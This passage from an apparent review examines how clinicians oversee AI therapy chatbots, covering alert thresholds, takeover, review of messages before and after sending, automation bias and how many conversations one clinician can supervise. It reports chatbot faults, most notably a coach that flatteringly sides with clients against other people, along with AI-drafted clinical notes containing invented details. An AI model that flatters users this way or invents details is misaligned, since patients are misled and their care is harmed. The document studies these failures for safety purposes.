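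If every patient at real risk would come to harm without a takeover, the 15% from the example is well above this threshold, and the clinician should respond to every alert. But if only one in ten of those patients would come to harm, the chance of harm per alert is 1.5%, and the clinician should not interrupt. A clinic that finds this unacceptable has probably undervalued the harm. Setting the harm at 100 means counting a suicide attempt as no worse than 50 needless interruptions. Setting it at 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.4%, so the clinician should respond even when the chance of harm is 1.5%.

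The threshold also depends on what the clinician can do. If the clinician can only offer a phone number that the agent has already given, a takeover might prevent only 5% of the harm, and the threshold rises to 40%. The threshold can be lower for less intrusive responses, such as having a clinician read the conversation without joining it or having the agent ask a direct question first.

### A score for deciding who comes first

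When several patients need attention, a clinic also needs to rank them. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, published a score for this purpose. It ranks recorded sessions led by human therapists, so that supervisors can review the most urgent first:

score = (0.40*R* + 0.35*S* + 0.25(1 − *E*)) × (1 + *V*)

*R* is the patient's risk, *S* the severity of symptoms and *E* the therapist's experience, each from 0 to 1. *V* measures mood swings as the average change in emotional tone from one sentence to the next. Scores above 0.7 call for immediate attention, scores from 0.4 to 0.7 for early review, and lower scores for routine review.

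For example, a patient with a risk and severity of 0.5 and a steady mood scores 0.375 with the most experienced therapist (*E* = 1), which is routine. With a novice (*E* = 0.2), the same patient scores 0.575 and gets an early review. If the patient's mood also swings (*V* = 0.3), the score rises to about 0.75, and the supervisor should look immediately.

Including the therapist's experience in the score is sensible because a novice is more likely to need help with a difficult patient, but it can also make the score understate the danger. A patient with a risk and severity of 0.9 scores only 0.675 with the most experienced therapist, just below the threshold for immediate attention. The design partly avoids this problem because disclosures of suicidal thoughts or abuse, the cases where takeover matters most, trigger an immediate alert whatever the score.

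The validation is also limited. Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 22 recorded screening interviews conducted by a virtual character rather than a therapist. It identified risk correctly in 63.6% of them, with an error range of 41% to 85%. Five clinical supervisors gave its urgency ratings an average of 3.9 out of 5, but nobody checked whether patients with high scores later came to harm. Moods varied so little in these interviews that the mood term changed the scores by less than 2%. Risk and severity came from the same depression questionnaire, so the score effectively counted depression twice.

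To use the score for live takeover, a clinic would have to recalculate it during the conversation. The clinic would also need a value for the AI agent's experience. Using the same value for every conversation with the agent would raise or lower all the scores without helping to rank them.

### Waiting for a clinician

An alert can arrive and still go unanswered if each clinician assumes that someone else is dealing with it. Sona's alerts go to a shared messaging channel, where the first clinician to respond posts an eyes emoji. The system then keeps reminding that clinician until they record the outcome. Glasner and colleagues report that all 365 alerts arrived and that clinicians first tried to contact people after about 11 minutes on average, though some waited nearly an hour.

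In the first phase, when the clinicians could only telephone, they reached 31% of the people who triggered alerts. In the second, when they could also send text messages, they reached 42%. Supportiv's moderators, who were already in the chat, followed up an average of 71 seconds after an alert.

Sona's clinicians contacted people outside the app, escalating cases without taking over the conversation. Of the 56 people they failed to reach in the first phase, 48 talked to the chatbot again, in 444 conversations. A clinician who could speak in the app might have reached some of them. Others might have left as soon as a clinician appeared, since some people use a chatbot to avoid talking to a person.

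The agent needs something safe to do while the patient waits for a clinician. A patient who has just disclosed a suicide plan may feel rejected if the agent goes silent, or may get bad advice if it carries on as usual. Referring the patient to a crisis line can also go wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study of 29 chatbots, most of which offered emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them. A clinic should therefore write the contact details itself.

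Once Sword Health's system confirms a risk, it gives the agent detailed instructions based on established suicide-prevention guidelines. With these instructions, the estimated chance that psychologists would judge the agent's response appropriate rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. This improvement protects patients even when nobody answers the alert.

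Sometimes no clinician is free because several patients need one at once or nobody is on duty. Sona had no clinicians on duty at weekends, when eight of the 50 alerts from conversations occurred. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* reviewed a related kind of care and found much discussion of escalation, but no source that specified its triggers, time limits, fallback and response to failures in testable terms. A therapy clinic could, for example, pass an unanswered alert to a second clinician after two minutes and connect the patient to a crisis line after five. The agent should not promise that someone is about to join unless a clinician has accepted the alert.

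### Briefing, switching and handing back

A clinician who takes over has to know what the patient has already said. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* distinguishes warm takeovers, in which the clinician has been involved from time to time, from cold ones, in which the clinician has not. It proposes interrupting clinical agents at random and at risky moments to test how well clinicians take over. The tests would compare clinicians who receive only the health record with those who also receive the agent's raw history or a structured briefing. They would also measure how long a clinician takes to accept responsibility, which is a better measure than how long they take to open the chat.

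Commercial customer-service tools already pass the conversation, or a summary of it, to the person taking over. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) gives examples from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, but found no sign that these tools check whether that person has understood the conversation. A summary saves time, but if the agent misunderstood the patient, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues' system instead displays the exact lines behind an urgent alert, so the supervisor can disagree before acting. A good takeover briefing would put those lines before the summary.

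The patient may not notice when the clinician starts to speak. The Kyoto students knew that an operator might take over, and the change of voice was obvious to them despite the software. Patients in a text chat wouldn't have that cue. The operator also sometimes had to wait for a suitable moment to speak. In *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024) found that people spoke differently to a human-operated robot than to an autonomous one, for example in how fast they talked and how much they laughed. But the study compared separate conversations, so it can't show whether people notice a switch partway through one.

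A clinician who takes over should always say so and give their name and role. Sona's participants knew that a clinician might contact them, but several of those interviewed were still surprised. One was reluctant to give emergency contacts to "a person who called me out of the blue".

In the Kyoto system, the operator hands back control by clicking the microphone icon again. This is enough after a three-second remark about a holiday, but after a conversation about suicide, the clinician also has to decide whether the agent should continue and tell it what the patient has agreed to. Otherwise, the agent may return to an unfinished breathing exercise or contradict a new safety plan.

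Some systems return to normal without anyone deciding that they should. After Ash's detector confirms a suicide risk, the system monitors the agent's replies more closely for at most five turns or until the session ends, but the danger can last much longer. In the Sona study, the only participant who reported current suicidal thoughts to a clinician had triggered an alert a month earlier but had not answered calls, emails or texts. After a second alert, the participant replied by text and described concrete plans, and the clinician arranged for the local crisis service to check on them in person.

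## Clinician review of chatbot messages before and after sending

Clinicians who rely on alerts see only the conversations that look dangerous. Most bad replies, such as a wrong answer about medication or hasty agreement that a patient's sister is selfish, don't trigger an alert. To find these, someone has to read the chatbot's messages routinely. A clinician can do this before the patient sees them, within minutes after they are sent, or days later.

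If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking an antidepressant immediately, the outcome depends on when a clinician reads the message.

| When a clinician reads the message | How long the patient waits for the reply | What happens to the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending | Until a clinician is free to read it | The clinician deletes it, and the patient never sees it |
| Within 15 minutes of sending | No extra wait | The patient reads it, but probably gets the correction before the next dose |
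| The next day | No extra wait | The patient may already have missed a dose |
| Only if the conversation is in a sample | No extra wait | The patient may never get a correction, but the developer may prevent a repeat |

Review before sending protects best against bad advice, but it also delays good replies. If the same patient has a panic attack that evening and the chatbot drafts a sensible breathing exercise, waiting for approval prolongs the panic.

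A French medical chat service gives some idea of how much review before sending would slow a conversation. In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) studied the service, which lets members of the health insurer Alan send questions to a physician. Patients waited a median of 4.8 minutes for each reply from a physician, compared with 0.2 minutes in conversations with the company's chatbot, Mo. They also replied faster when Mo was involved, in 1.1 minutes instead of 2.8. At that pace, ten exchanges would take about 76 minutes with a physician and 13 with the chatbot. Approving a draft is usually quicker than writing a reply, so a conversation with review before sending would probably take somewhere between the two.

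### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

The most detailed measurements of review before sending come from general medicine, not therapy. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) uses a large language model to interview patients by text about their symptoms. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that avoids most of the delay caused by review by holding back only its medical advice.

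AMIE interviews the patient without waiting for a physician to approve its questions. A second program checks each reply before it is sent and removes any diagnosis or treatment recommendation specific to that patient. After the interview, AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reviews both drafts alongside the full conversation in an interface called the clinician cockpit. The physician can edit the drafts, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient therefore waits for the physician only after the interview.

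The researchers tried this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor repeated the scenario with AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle roughly 1.7 times as many patients. AMIE's notes were longer than human-written notes and took slightly longer to review. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

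Reviewers approved AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, often after editing it. Across all the drafts, including those by humans, they thought about 40% of sections needed a clinically significant change. They often added a missing test or advised more urgent care. They also corrected details that AMIE had invented and added ones it had left out. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

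The reviewers' edits also made some drafts worse. A separate group of physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses before and after editing, and found that the edits improved them in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. The edits also tended to make AMIE's choice of tests worse, although they improved its plans for follow-up. In 43.3% of cases, the evaluators thought the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

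The same reviewers were more helpful with drafts by early-career physicians, improving the diagnosis in 12 of 60. Those drafts were weaker to begin with, so there was more to correct. As chatbots improve, reviewers will find fewer errors to correct, but they will still have as many chances to introduce new ones.

Vedadi and colleagues offer other explanations. The reviewers had no training in this unfamiliar task, and the evaluators may have wanted a different kind of note. Unusually good drafts are also more likely to get worse than better by chance. The study was a simulation funded by Google, which also employed its authors. It gives good reason to doubt that a clinician's approval always improves a message, but it can't show how often approval would prevent harm to real patients.

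Separating questions from advice would be much harder in therapy, where a question can itself be the treatment. For example, a therapist may ask a perfectionist what would happen if they handed in an essay with a mistake in it. Holding such questions for approval would stop the session, but sending them without approval would leave much of the therapy unreviewed. A therapy chatbot could still hold a few kinds of message for approval, such as a suggested diagnosis, a comment on medication or a change to the treatment plan.

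### Watching live

Google's next study used real patients and a different kind of oversight. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 people who talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This time AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss at the appointment, and no physician approved its messages first.

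A physician watched every conversation with AMIE live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the conversation if someone was in danger, if AMIE seriously upset the patient, if its replies might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

None of the physicians stopped a conversation, but three made remarks to the patient. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE after it described the patient's past operation as upcoming.

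There were no stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic excluded people who needed emergency care and people whose main complaint was about their mental health. Patients knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often a therapist would need to stop a therapy chatbot.

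Watching live lets a physician correct a message the patient has already received faster than any other method. But it occupies one physician for the whole conversation, in addition to the one who sees the patient at the appointment. This is reasonable in an early safety study, but a clinic that had to do it permanently would save no staff time.

### Rating each message within 15 minutes

Alan's chatbot, Mo, lets physicians do other work between messages. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The most severe rating hides the message from the patient, who sees that something has been removed. The physician must then take over. The physician can also stop Mo at any time, after which it never rejoins the conversation. When Mo has finished, the physician reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or correct the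 advice.

Lizée and colleagues tested this arrangement for three weeks in autumn 2024. They randomly offered Mo to 474 patients, while 452 others waited for a physician as usual. Of those offered Mo, 340 chose to talk to it and 298 completed the conversation.

Physicians rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They rated 95% of the completed conversations good or excellent. One conversation contained a potentially dangerous inaccuracy, but the physicians considered no conversation dangerous overall. The researchers report that the three hidden messages caused no harm.

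The 15-minute limit allowed a patient to read all of Mo's advice and leave the chat before the physician had to rate the first message. A typical exchange with Mo took a little over a minute, and Mo sent only about four messages per conversation. Physicians may often have rated messages much sooner than the rule required, but only the message at the end guaranteed that each patient heard from a physician. A clinic that copies this arrangement should keep that final message or set a time limit shorter than its usual conversation.

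Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who waited for a physician, with an average rating of 4.58 out of 5 compared with 4.42. They also found the information clearer, while their ratings for trust and empathy were about the same. Only 20% of patients gave ratings. A physician also finished every conversation, so the ratings don't show what patients would think of Mo alone.

The trial compared patients' experiences but did not compare their safety. Physicians rated Mo's messages, but nobody rated the physicians' own messages in the same way, so it is unclear whether a busy doctor would do better or worse than 3.6%. Alan funded the study and employed five of its six authors.

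Mo also does not handle the patients a therapy chatbot would treat. Humans handled 640 of the 1,566 conversations during its working hours because they concerned administrative matters such as insurance or showed signs of mental distress. A therapy service could adopt the same review procedure, but it should not expect the same error rate.

### Therabot: correcting messages after sending

Therabot, a text chatbot from Dartmouth College, has been tested in a trial of therapy itself. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began the work in 2019 and in 2025 published the first trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Therabot uses a language model that its developers trained further on expert-curated mental health dialogues. It draws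 on newer forms of cognitive behavioural therapy.

The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial in which Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to the chatbot Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group received a daily prompt to talk to the chatbot. For the next four, they could keep using it without prompts.

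Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than the waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Participants rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, and rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients in outpatient therapy rate theirs with a therapist.

Staff monitored all of Therabot's replies but did not approve them before they were sent. Brodeur and colleagues report that staff contacted participants after an inappropriate reply or when there was an immediate safety concern. Vedadi and colleagues report that a conversation could reach a human clinician within minutes. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies,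 such as medical advice.

That is about one intervention for every four people in the Therabot group, although some people may have needed more than one. These numbers include only staff interventions, so they leave out any bad replies that staff missed or considered too minor to correct.

Staff involvement matters much more for the trial's safety results than for its symptom results. Most participants probably never heard from staff about a reply, so the 28 interventions are unlikely to explain much of the average improvement. But the trial can't show that Therabot is safe without staff involvement.

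The waiting-list comparison also limits the symptom results. People on the list received no chatbot or daily prompts and knew they were waiting for help, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of regular attention or of expecting to get better. The trial also had no group that used Therabot without staff review, though such a group would be difficult to justify ethically in a first trial.

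Heinz has since described a use in which the timing of review would matter more. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he imagines a patient using the chatbot as a guide during an exposure exercise assigned in therapy. For instance, a patient who fears crowds might stand in a busy shop and ask whether to stay or leave. If the chatbot suggests leaving, it may strengthen the fear the exercise was meant to reduce. Reviewing the exchange that evening can't change what the patient did, but the therapist can use the exchange to plan the next attempt.

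### Reviewing a sample of 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians, reviews only some of the conversations with its AI coach, a chatbot that patients can use between therapy sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months. They decided against having clinicians read every message, partly because people are bad at watching for rare errors.

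Clinicians do much of their work before any conversation begins. Psychologists wrote instructions for the coach to help patients practise skills and reflect. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide patients through traumatic memories or handle a crisis. Before releasing a new version, the company tests it on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety, then gradually reveals that they are taking more of their medication than prescribed.

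Two language models receive each message from the patient at the same time. One drafts the coach's reply, and the other checks the message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. The reply is sent only if this safety model finds no serious concern, so software rather than a clinician does the check before sending.

If the safety model detects a milder concern, the coach asks about the patient's safety and suggests sources of help. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays the American crisis line number and notifies the patient's therapist, who then decides whether the patient can use the coach again. Therapists can also read their patients' conversations and turn the coach off for one patient or all of them.

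Scult and colleagues do not report how long therapists take to respond. Until they do, the patient has only the crisis line.

After each conversation, another language model scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They give priority to conversations that raised a safety concern and read a larger share of those that scored poorly or were unusually long. They also read a random sample of the others to find problems that the automated scores miss.

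Reviewers judged flagged conversations to be of lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. This shows that the automated scores help reviewers find poor conversations, but not how many they miss. If the model flags a fraction *f* of all conversations, the share of poor conversations that it flags is:

share = 4*f* / (1 + 3*f*)

If the model flags 5% of conversations, it finds only about 17% of the poor ones. It would have to flag 20% to find half. Scult and colleagues do not say what fraction it flags, so despite the fourfold difference, reviewers could be seeing most of the poor conversations or only a few.

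Some conversations are also flagged because the safety system intervened correctly. Reviewers were less likely to find fault with a low-scoring conversation if the safety system had already stepped in. The scoring model may give a conversation a low score because it ended abruptly, even when ending it was the right decision.

### What reviewers found, and how the company responded

Reviewers noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources. The mistake is understandable, since someone having a panic attack may write that they can't breathe or think they are dying. But showing them a crisis number may seem to confirm the fear of danger that drives the panic. The company adjusted the model's thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced unnecessary interruptions without worsening detection of real danger, but they give no figures.

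Reviewers also found that the coach was too quick to take patients' side in disputes with other people. In one of the company's invented test conversations, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder who snaps at them. The coach calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests some distance, and then tells the client that protecting themselves is the right decision. It never asks what else might be going on. An automated evaluator rated the conversation unacceptable because the coach agreed too much.

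Each of these replies sounds supportive on its own. The problem is easier to see in a whole conversation, and easier still when the same pattern appears in many conversations. This gives review after sending an advantage over review before sending.

The company found that the coach received so much of the earlier conversation that its replies gradually came to reflect the client's point of view, so it reduced the amount of history the coach could use. Scult and colleagues report a measurable improvement on their test for excessive agreement, again without figures. But with less history, the coach may not take into account that the client described the same friend last week as their main source of support.

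Both corrections help later patients more than those whose conversations revealed the problem. Someone who had already ended a friendship on the coach's advice would benefit only if a reviewer or therapist contacted them.

The paper is useful for explaining how such a system works, but its evidence that the system works well and keeps patients safe is weak. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have come to more or less harm with a different kind of review, or without the coach. Patients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a language model made that judgement from the text, and patients who sound more hopeful may not feel better the next day. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

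### Supervision over a whole course of treatment

A reviewer who carefully reads a whole conversation can still miss harm that builds up over many conversations. Suppose a patient with social anxiety rehearses a difficult phone call with a chatbot. The chatbot is encouraging, the call goes well, and a reviewer would rightly approve of the conversation. But after two months of such rehearsals, the patient can't phone anyone without rehearsing first, so the rehearsals have replaced one form of avoidance with another.

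Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose a kind of oversight that could detect this. They model it on clinical supervision, in which a therapist regularly discusses cases with another clinician, who may notice problems the therapist is too close to see. Someone would follow each patient's chatbot use across sessions, looking for growing dependence, avoidance or distorted beliefs, with clear rules for reporting harm and deciding who should respond.

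Williams and colleagues argue that existing safety systems focus on suicide and self-harm because those harms are the most visible and most likely to lead to lawsuits. Their proposal also covers how developers choose a chatbot's values and train it, and they want developers to justify all of this to regulators.

Supervision of the kind Williams and colleagues propose would differ from Grow Therapy's review mainly in following one patient over many conversations. In the phone call example, the reviewer would compare how often the patient rehearses now with how often they did a month ago. Grow's automated scores and sampled reviews judge one conversation at a time, and Grow uses the findings to improve the coach for everyone.

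The proposal is untested, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to develop ways to track how conversations change over time. A rise in use is also hard to interpret. A patient may talk to the chatbot more because they are becoming dependent on it, having a bad month or practising what their therapist suggested, and the transcripts alone may not be enough to tell which.

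The patient's own therapist is often in the best position to tell, because they know what the treatment is meant to achieve and can ask whether the patient has made any calls alone. Grow Therapy already lets therapists read these conversations, but they may not do so. In the Boston study of AMIE, clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read the patient's conversation or its summary before the appointment. Those clinicians had one conversation to read per patient, while a therapist might have dozens.

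A clinic that wants this kind of supervision would therefore need to set aside time for it, perhaps once a month for each patient, and decide how to act on the findings. A therapist whose patient has come to rely on rehearsals can discuss it with them and limit their use of the chatbot. If many patients rely on rehearsals, the developer should change how the chatbot responds to requests for them.

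## Workload, attention and how many conversations one clinician can supervise

Controlling an agent takes a clinician's time before, during and after a session. Someone has to write the agent's lines or instructions in advance. A remote operator works hardest while the patient is talking. A supervisor whose agent rarely makes mistakes may have almost nothing to do for hours, and then has to spot one bad reply among hundreds of good ones. Reducing one kind of work often increases another. For example, software that chooses the lines leaves the operator with less to do, but someone then has to monitor the software.

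### Writing the agent's words

Elbeleidy, Reddy and Williams argue in *The Invisible Labor of Authoring Dialogue for Teleoperated Socially Assistive Robots* that writing a robot's lines is invisible labour, meaning work that a job requires but that employers overlook or undervalue. They interviewed nine experienced operators, apparently the same nine as in *Beyond the Session*. A therapist who speaks through a robot needs each sentence written beforehand or has to type it while the child waits, whereas a therapist without one can improvise.

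Learning to do this takes time too. One interviewee, who had led therapy groups and later founded a robotics company, saw many therapists give up before mastering the software. The work got easier for those who persisted, but they still spent a lot of time writing.

One group of operators kept lessons on a shared drive, and another interviewee could draw on hundreds of ready-made lessons. Reusing lessons saved only some of the work, because each child has different goals and tastes. One operator noticed that a child kept talking about Lego, so they looked up facts about it and added them to the robot. Another left loud songs out of the robot's playlist for a child who hated noise. The therapist's files that Elbeleidy and colleagues studied in 2021 held 512 prepared lines, which would take about eight and a half hours to write at a minute each.

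Elbeleidy and colleagues infer that much of this writing is unpaid, because American therapists usually earn an hourly rate for time with clients. They did not measure how many hours the operators spent on it. They recommend better writing tools, a platform where therapists can sell their material to one another, and laws that count preparation as work.

A language model could now draft most of the lines, so the therapist would spend less time writing and more time checking. Checking is quicker, but experiments with physicians suggest it is easy to do badly.

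### Operating during a session

*Affective and Engagement Issues in the Conception and Assessment* (Rouaix, Retru-Chavastel and colleagues, 2017) describes 27 sessions at a Paris hospital in which a NAO robot helped a therapist treat nine people with dementia. The therapist sat with the patient and the robot while an engineer at the back of the room controlled the robot's speech and movements from a computer. The screen had a tab for each part of the session and a bar of quick reactions, such as laughing, applauding or asking the patient to look at the robot.

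The engineer had written the software and knew where every button was, but operating the robot still took sustained attention. Rouaix and colleagues expect that anyone else would need extensive training. Sessions with the robot averaged about 23 minutes and occupied two staff members, compared with 18 minutes for the therapist alone. Each robot session took about 47 minutes of staff time, two and a half times as much, not counting the time to carry in the computer and connect the robot.

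Rouaix and colleagues suggest linking actions so that one button starts a sequence, and having the software pick a phrase whenever the operator presses "encourage". With fewer buttons, the therapist might manage the robot alone from a tablet. They warn that too much automation would make the robot less natural.

A robot can also lighten a therapist's work. Rouaix and colleagues cite a study of physiotherapy for 13 older adults in which a NAO robot demonstrated the exercises, leaving the physiotherapist free to help patients move. The robot reduced the physiotherapist's work by taking over a repetitive physical task, whereas a robot that holds a conversation gives its operator a new task.

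Operators make mistakes even with one patient and a limited set of buttons. *Field Observations of Therapists Conducting Virtual Reality Exposure Treatment* (Brinkman, Sandino and van der Mast, 2009) covers 14 sessions in which six therapists treated fear of flying. The therapists played an unsuitable recording 20 times, such as a pilot's or purser's announcement at the wrong moment. They began 93% of the sessions with a similar flight pattern, so software could probably run the opening and leave them fewer buttons to press.

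Therapists have rarely rated this workload. Performers operated the Furhat robot and rated its controls, and a psychology student kept a diary while supervising a learning robot in a classroom. None of them had to treat a patient at the same time.

### Watching for rare errors

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on watching for rare events, to find out why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. Volunteers sat for two hours in front of a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one small step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer took a double step, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Regular breaks prevented it,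 and telling people how well they were doing also helped.

The double steps made up about 0.7% of the pointer's movements, so they were about as rare as bad replies from a good chatbot might be. But Mackworth's percentages don't transfer directly to therapy. Reading a conversation is more interesting than watching a dial, which should help a clinician stay alert. However, a bad reply can be harder to spot than a double step because it can read as smoothly as a good one.

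An alert clinician can still approve a bad reply because of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

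These radiologists graded images, but physicians also miss errors in text. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Their task is the closest match to a clinician reviewing a therapy chatbot's messages.

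Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians who had taken a course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% among those who received wrong advice in three of six cases and 84.9% among those who received only correct advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, accuracy in those cases was about 23 points lower.

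People also defer to software more when its answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A therapist may not have met the patient's sister, and can't check an agent's statement that "it sounds as if your sister doesn't respect you" in a reference book, the way a physician can check a drug dose.

But checking can work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This was probably easier than checking a chatbot, because errors were common enough that reviewers would expect them, and a clinician who was at the appointment can compare the note with what they remember. Even there, reviewers found missing information harder to notice than wrong information, and an agent's failure to ask about suicide is an omission of this kind.

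A clinic supervising a therapy agent could add messages with known faults to the review queue, keep them from reaching patients, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would make faults less rare and give reviewers the feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers. It would also show the clinic what share of faults its reviewers catch.

### Does reading every message make patients safer?

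Suppose a therapy service sends 1,000 messages a day, five of them faulty. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each message needs about 5.6 hours to check them all. If the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty messages, two still get through. A reviewer who misses two-thirds of them, as Biro's physicians did, would let more than three through on average.

Twenty seconds may also be too little. Primary care physicians typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. At that rate of 36 seconds per message, 1,000 messages would take ten hours.

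The reviewer could instead spend the 5.6 hours on 200 messages that software has flagged, at 100 seconds each. If slower reading raises the share of faults caught from 60% to 90%, the result depends on how many of the five faulty messages the software flags.

| How the reviewer spends 5.6 hours | Faulty messages read | Average number caught | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 messages, 20 seconds each | 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
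| 200 flagged messages, including 4 of the 5 faulty ones | 4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 200 flagged messages, including 3 of the 5 faulty ones | 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

With these numbers, selective reading is safer than reading everything if the software flags more than two-thirds of the faults. But a filter like the one Grow Therapy uses to choose conversations for review would find only half of the faults if it flagged a fifth of messages, so reading everything would catch more.

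Reviewing every message could be worse than reviewing none if reviewers spoil good messages. In the example, the reviewer fixes three faults, so if all faults are equally serious, spoiling more than three of the 995 good messages (about 0.3%) would do more harm than good. This could happen, since physicians who edited the diagnoses of Google's AMIE worsened more of them than they improved, but those physicians were rewriting long clinical notes. A clinic can lower the risk by letting reviewers block or question a message but not reword it, although blocking a good message still makes the patient wait.

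Another danger is that a company may release a weaker agent because it expects reviewers to catch the mistakes. Eight extra faulty messages in the 1,000 would be enough to cancel the benefit of review. If the reviewer still caught 60% of the 13 faulty messages, an average of 7.8 would be corrected and 5.2 would reach patients, slightly more than the five that would reach them from the better agent without review.

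Reviewing everything can therefore reduce safety under some conditions. The evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments in general medicine, since Grow Therapy did not compare its sampling with full review. Full review makes most sense for a new agent, whose faults are more common and whose automatic filters are untested.

Approving AI-drafted replies also does not reliably save time compared with writing them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff seldom used the drafts and almost always edited the ones they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations also found that drafts could add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient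 portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*.

### How many conversations at once

Engineers have a simple formula for how many robots one person can operate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. One is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The other is how much attention it then needs. They call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out:

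fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

If an agent can talk to a patient for nine minutes and then needs one minute of a clinician's attention, one clinician can supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 conversations. While the first agent talks, the clinician can spend one minute on each of the nine others.

By this formula, a clinician who must approve every message can supervise only a few conversations. If a chatbot sends one message a minute and the clinician spends 20 seconds on each, the unattended time is 40 seconds and the fan-out is only three. Engineers want agents that learn from corrections because fewer corrections mean longer unattended time, which raises the fan-out.

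But attention time is easy to underestimate. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what to do and giving the command. They think working out the situation is probably the main limit on the number of robots, and it gets harder as that number grows. If a clinician with ten patients needs an extra half-minute to recall who each one is, attention time rises to 1.5 minutes and fan-out falls to seven.

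The Kyoto listening agent shows how large this error can be. Its operator listened to one conversation the whole time, and so could make sensible remarks when taking over. This happened about 4.5 times in an eight-minute conversation, for about three seconds each time. Counting only those 13.5 seconds as attention, and not the listening, gives a fan-out of about 35.

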